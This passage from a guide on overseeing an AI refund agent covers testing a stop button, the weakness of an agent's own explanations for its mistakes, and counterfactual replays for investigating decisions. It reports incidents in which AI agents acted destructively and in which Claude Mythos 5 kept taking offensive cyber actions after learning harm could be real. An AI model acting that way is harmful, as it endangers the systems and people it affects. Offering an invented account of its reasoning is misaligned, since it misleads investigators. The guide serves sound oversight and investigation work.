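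Staff should test the stop button while the agent is processing made-up orders, and measure how long the last action takes to stop. The button fails the test if it ends the conversation but queued payments still go through.

### Finding out why an agent made a mistake

If a manager asks the agent why it refunded the scratched lamp, the answer is newly generated text, as were the Replit agent's claim to have panicked and the PocketOS agent's "confession". The model can reread the earlier messages if they are still in its context, but it has no memory of the calculation that produced the payment. A leading question, such as whether the customer's anger affected the decision, may influence the answer. Investigators can use such explanations to decide where to look, but they need to check them against the record.

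Even what a model writes before it acts may not explain the action. In the four security incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. To test whether a belief that nothing was real explained its behaviour, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation and let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so that belief can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

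The shop can investigate its own mistakes in the same way. To find out whether the customer's anger affected the refund, an engineer could replay the request 100 times as written and 100 times in polite language, with everything else unchanged. If the agent pays 60 times in the first set and 58 in the second, anger probably made little difference, but if it pays only 20 times in the second, the tone clearly mattered. The engineer needs the original photo, policy and model version, and has to put the payment tool in test mode so that the replays don't issue real refunds.
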